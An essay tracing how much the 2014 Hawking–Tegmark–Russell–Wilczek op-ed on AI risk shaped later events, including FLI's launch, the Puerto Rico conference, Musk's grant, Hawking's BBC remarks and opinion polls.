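According to Tegmark, about thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area came to his house on 15 March 2014. They agreed that the institute's first major goal should be to bring research on AI safety into the mainstream. Wilczek suggested starting with an op-ed. Tegmark then approached Hawking and Russell, who both agreed to join. The article went through many rounds of editing, but the New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected it, so Tegmark posted it on his own Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, emailed to say she was thrilled and would put it at the top.

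So the op-ed was Wilczek's idea, and he did more than sign a finished text. Tegmark also writes that he had not yet met Russell; they first met that June, in a Paris café. Their agreement is therefore slightly better evidence than it would seem from their shared board memberships.

Tegmark doesn't mention *Transcendence* when he tells this story. The plan to write an op-ed came about five weeks before the film's release, and newspaper editors had already turned the article down several times. The authors probably added the film as a news hook, perhaps quite late. Without it they would still have had an article, but might have published it in a different week and with a duller opening.

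Tegmark's claim about the wave of coverage is harder to accept. He was understandably delighted by the front page, but most of the press coverage followed The Independent's version in May. If the op-ed did trigger a wave, The Independent's headline about Hawking probably contributed more than Arianna Huffington did.

FLI held its launch at 7 pm on Saturday 24 May, in an MIT lecture hall that Tegmark describes as packed. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, lists five speakers, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator. George Church and Ting Wu spoke on genetics, and Andrew McAfee on how technology creates wealth and inequality. Wilczek spoke on AI in the near term and Jaan Tallinn on AI in the long term. The op-ed divides the subject in roughly the same way, with who controls AI as the near-term question and whether anyone can control it as the long-term one.

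The op-ed doesn't seem to have brought any of these people in. The Future of Humanity Institute listed Alda, Church, Tallinn and Wilczek as members of FLI's board, so four of the six people on stage already belonged to the organisation. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) notes that Tallinn also co-founded CSER and that Church advised it. Some of the people who filled the hall may have come to see Alda.

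### Bostrom's book and Musk's money

*Superintelligence* can't be a consequence of the op-ed, because Oxford University Press must have had the text well before April to publish it in July. The op-ed might have helped the book find readers, but Elon Musk's recommendation is a more obvious cause of its popularity. In early August he told his Twitter followers that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". It became a New York Times bestseller, and Bill Gates also recommended it.

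Tegmark names Musk and Gates among the technology leaders who joined in after the op-ed, but both recommended Bostrom's book as reading. Khatchadourian also writes that Hawking "echoed" Bostrom's warning, although Hawking had signed the op-ed eleven weeks before the book came out. The description fits Hawking's later BBC interview better, and it suggests that by the end of 2015 people were treating the book as the origin of the warnings.

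Musk may have been persuaded without either text. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and in June 2014 he said he put money into AI companies partly to keep an eye on a technology that might be dangerous. He had also filmed his brief appearance in *Transcendence* before FLI existed.

Musk's most famous remark that year was unplanned. In October he spoke at MIT for an hour about space, and at the end a student asked him about AI. Tegmark, who met Musk there, complains that most of the media reported only his answer about "summoning the demon".

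### Hawking on the BBC

In a December 2014 interview, the BBC asked Hawking about an upgrade to the system he used to communicate, according to Ingram's notice for the computing department at Imperial College London. Motor neurone disease had left him unable to speak, and the new software used a basic form of AI to predict his next word from his past writing. Hawking said that primitive AI had already proved very useful, then warned, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

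These fourteen words probably reached more people than anything in the op-ed. There is no good count of readers or viewers for either, so this judgement is based on the kind of response they got. Most coverage of the op-ed repeated it without comment. Several computer scientists and Ray Kurzweil replied to the interview, and Ingram's notice included a video by Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial, whom it introduced as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook.

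Hawking's December sentence was also easier to report, because it had no condition attached and came from him alone. The op-ed's nearest equivalent includes the condition "unless we learn how to avoid the risks" and has four authors. In May, journalists had to leave out the condition and the other three authors to get a simple story about a frightened genius.

The interview was about Hawking's software, so the op-ed did not lead to it directly. But signing the op-ed had made interviewers associate him with AI. In June the comedian John Oliver had asked him about it on American television, and Hawking replied that AI could be a real danger in the not too distant future. It's hard to see why else Oliver would have raised the subject that month. The op-ed may therefore have had its largest effect on the public by getting the world's best-known scientist to talk about AI. But he was already on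 CSER's advisory board and might well have started talking about AI without the op-ed.

The Conversation article said that Hawking had "revived the debate", then traced that debate through Alan Turing in 1950, several films and Solomonoff. It didn't mention the op-ed, which was seven months old. Even a sympathetic academic writing a short history of the idea had apparently forgotten the op-ed or never seen it.

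### The Puerto Rico conference

The strongest evidence that the op-ed sped anything up comes from FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Tegmark calls it the "next goal" of the campaign that had started with the op-ed. He wanted the leading AI researchers to meet the people who were worried about their work. He expected this to be difficult because the organisers were outsiders and the subject was controversial.

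Tegmark tried to make the invitation attractive. The meeting was at a beach resort in January, and attendance was free because Tallinn paid. The organisers chose the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", and kept journalists out. Khatchadourian quotes Tegmark as saying that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights.

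Tegmark thought teaming up with Russell mattered most. Through Russell, AI leaders from universities and companies joined the organising committee, among them DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Attendees included Vernor Vinge, Musk, Bostrom, Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who helped to found OpenAI later that year. Thomas Dietterich also attended, and soon afterwards wrote that doomsday scenarios were closer to science fiction than science.

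Tegmark first contacted Russell to ask him to sign the op-ed. If the op-ed started their partnership, and the partnership brought in the researchers, then the op-ed contributed to the conference. The conference is the only later event that a participant's own account links to the op-ed step by step.

But they could probably have met without the op-ed. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from a Cambridge humanities research centre, credits CSER as joint organiser of the conference. Russell and Tegmark were both advisers to CSER, so any of its founders could have introduced them. Russell had also chaired his own panel on the subject in Beijing and would have been an obvious person to invite. The op-ed may have had a small effect by saving a few months.

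Those who attended drew up an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 11 January. The *AI Open Letter* calls research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely", and states that there are concrete directions researchers can pursue today. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The letter repeats the op-ed's request less dramatically. The op-ed ended with reaping the benefits of AI and avoiding the risks, and the letter has the same aim but refers to "pitfalls", which Tegmark considers the letter's most alarmist word.

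The milder language did little to tone down press coverage. Statt (2015) began *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Tegmark recalls another headline about preventing a "robot uprising", illustrated with murderous Terminators.

Sceptical researchers could dismiss the op-ed, written by three physicists and one computer scientist, as the work of people outside the field. The open letter was much harder to dismiss this way because DeepMind's founders and IBM researchers had signed it. If one document made concern about AI respectable among the people building it, it was more likely the open letter than the op-ed.

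Musk's $10 million came out of the same conference, but FLI's connection to him began with Bostrom's book. Tegmark writes that Musk "appeared on our radar" with the August tweet about *Superintelligence*. Tegmark contacted him, spoke to him by phone a few weeks later, and recruited him to FLI's advisory board.

On 27 December Musk almost withdrew. He feared that a safety programme might give people a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would carry on while paying lip service to safety. This is a serious objection to the op-ed's request for more research, which the op-ed assumed could only help. Tegmark argued that the money would bring more AI researchers into the subject, and Musk offered $5 million over three years, then suggested doubling it. He announced the gift at the conference on 4 January without naming a sum, because SpaceX had a launch due that week and didn't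 want the distraction.

About 300 research teams applied for roughly $100 million, ten times what Musk had given, and a panel of reviewers chose 37 of them. Many researchers were therefore willing to work on AI safety if someone paid them, so a lack of funding may partly explain the op-ed's complaint that hardly anyone was doing so. The op-ed could have helped FLI get Musk's donation by making the group look worth his time, but Tegmark doesn't say that Musk had read it.

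### Polls

Polls could test the op-ed's effect on the public only if they had included the same question shortly before and shortly after April 2014. The best-known polls of the period came too late. In spring 2015 Monmouth University surveyed about 1,000 American adults, and 44% were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In early 2016 YouGov surveyed about 2,000 British adults for the British Science Association, and 36% thought that the development of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival.

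Neither result shows that fear had risen, because neither pollster had an earlier figure to compare it with. The respondents had also heard from Musk and from Hawking on the BBC, and had grown up with the *Terminator* films. Monmouth repeated its question in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and found 55% worried. Opinion had moved only eleven points in eight years of rapid progress in AI, so one newspaper article is unlikely to have moved it far in 2014.

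Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, before the op-ed. The median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI by about 2050. On average, respondents gave a roughly one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Fewer than a third of those invited replied, and some of the groups surveyed were already interested in the subject, so the survey is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. But it shows that a fair number of them were already worried, even if few had said so in public. Tegmark writes that many of the concerned researchers he knew kept quiet for fear of looking like "alarmist technophobes".

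### Later uses of the text

Hawking kept using the op-ed's words for the rest of his life. In October 2016 he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. In his speech, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he repeated the "biggest event" line, but more cautiously, changing "would be" to "could be". He also repeated the prediction that today's achievements will pale beside those of the coming decades, and the hope of eradicating disease and poverty.

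He also said that AI "could develop a will of its own", a reason for machines to escape control that was missing from the op-ed. This idea is close to the film plot that Russell had spent years telling people to forget.

Hawking told the audience that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and added, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" This is the most direct testimony that the op-ed led to something, but he was joking at a party. Huw Price, the centre's academic director, already thought the subject mattered, having co-founded CSER two years before the op-ed.

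The following year Hawking recommended Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* with a sentence that the publisher, Penguin Random House, still displays. It is the op-ed's last sentence with three words added, and Tegmark had probably helped to write the original. It must come from the Huffington Post version, because it includes the phrase "scientists, industrialists and generals", which The Independent's editors had cut, and a grammatical slip that they had corrected. The publisher's page also quotes a Wall Street Journal reviewer who thought the idea of superintelligence running amok had gained credence "partly thanks to Mr. Tegmark".

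*Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death, has a chapter on whether AI will outsmart us. Several passages are almost identical to the op-ed's, including the warning about our potentially worst mistake, the line about AI outsmarting financial markets, the question of whether anyone can control AI, and the joke about aliens. The chapter makes a better case than the op-ed because it also explains that the real danger is competence, not malice. Only Hawking's name is on the cover, so many readers must think the alien joke is his.

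Russell kept his own version of the joke, with its out-of-office reply, for *Human Compatible*, and TIME's *Stuart Russell*, a profile, repeats it.

Scholars also cite the op-ed, usually as an example of eminent people worrying about AI. One bibliographic record lists The Independent's version as a journal article beginning on page 9,313,474, a number that software evidently took from the web address. Campaigners have collected the op-ed's sentence about short-term and long-term control as a ready-made argument for policymakers.

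The "biggest event" line has lasted longest. Russell named his first Reith Lecture after it in 2021. The announcement, which a blog reproduced as *Reith Lectures 2021* (2021), quoted the line as something Hawking had said in 2014 and did not mention that Russell had written it himself. BBC Radio 4's description of the recording was fairer, saying that Russell would explain what had led him and Hawking to say it.
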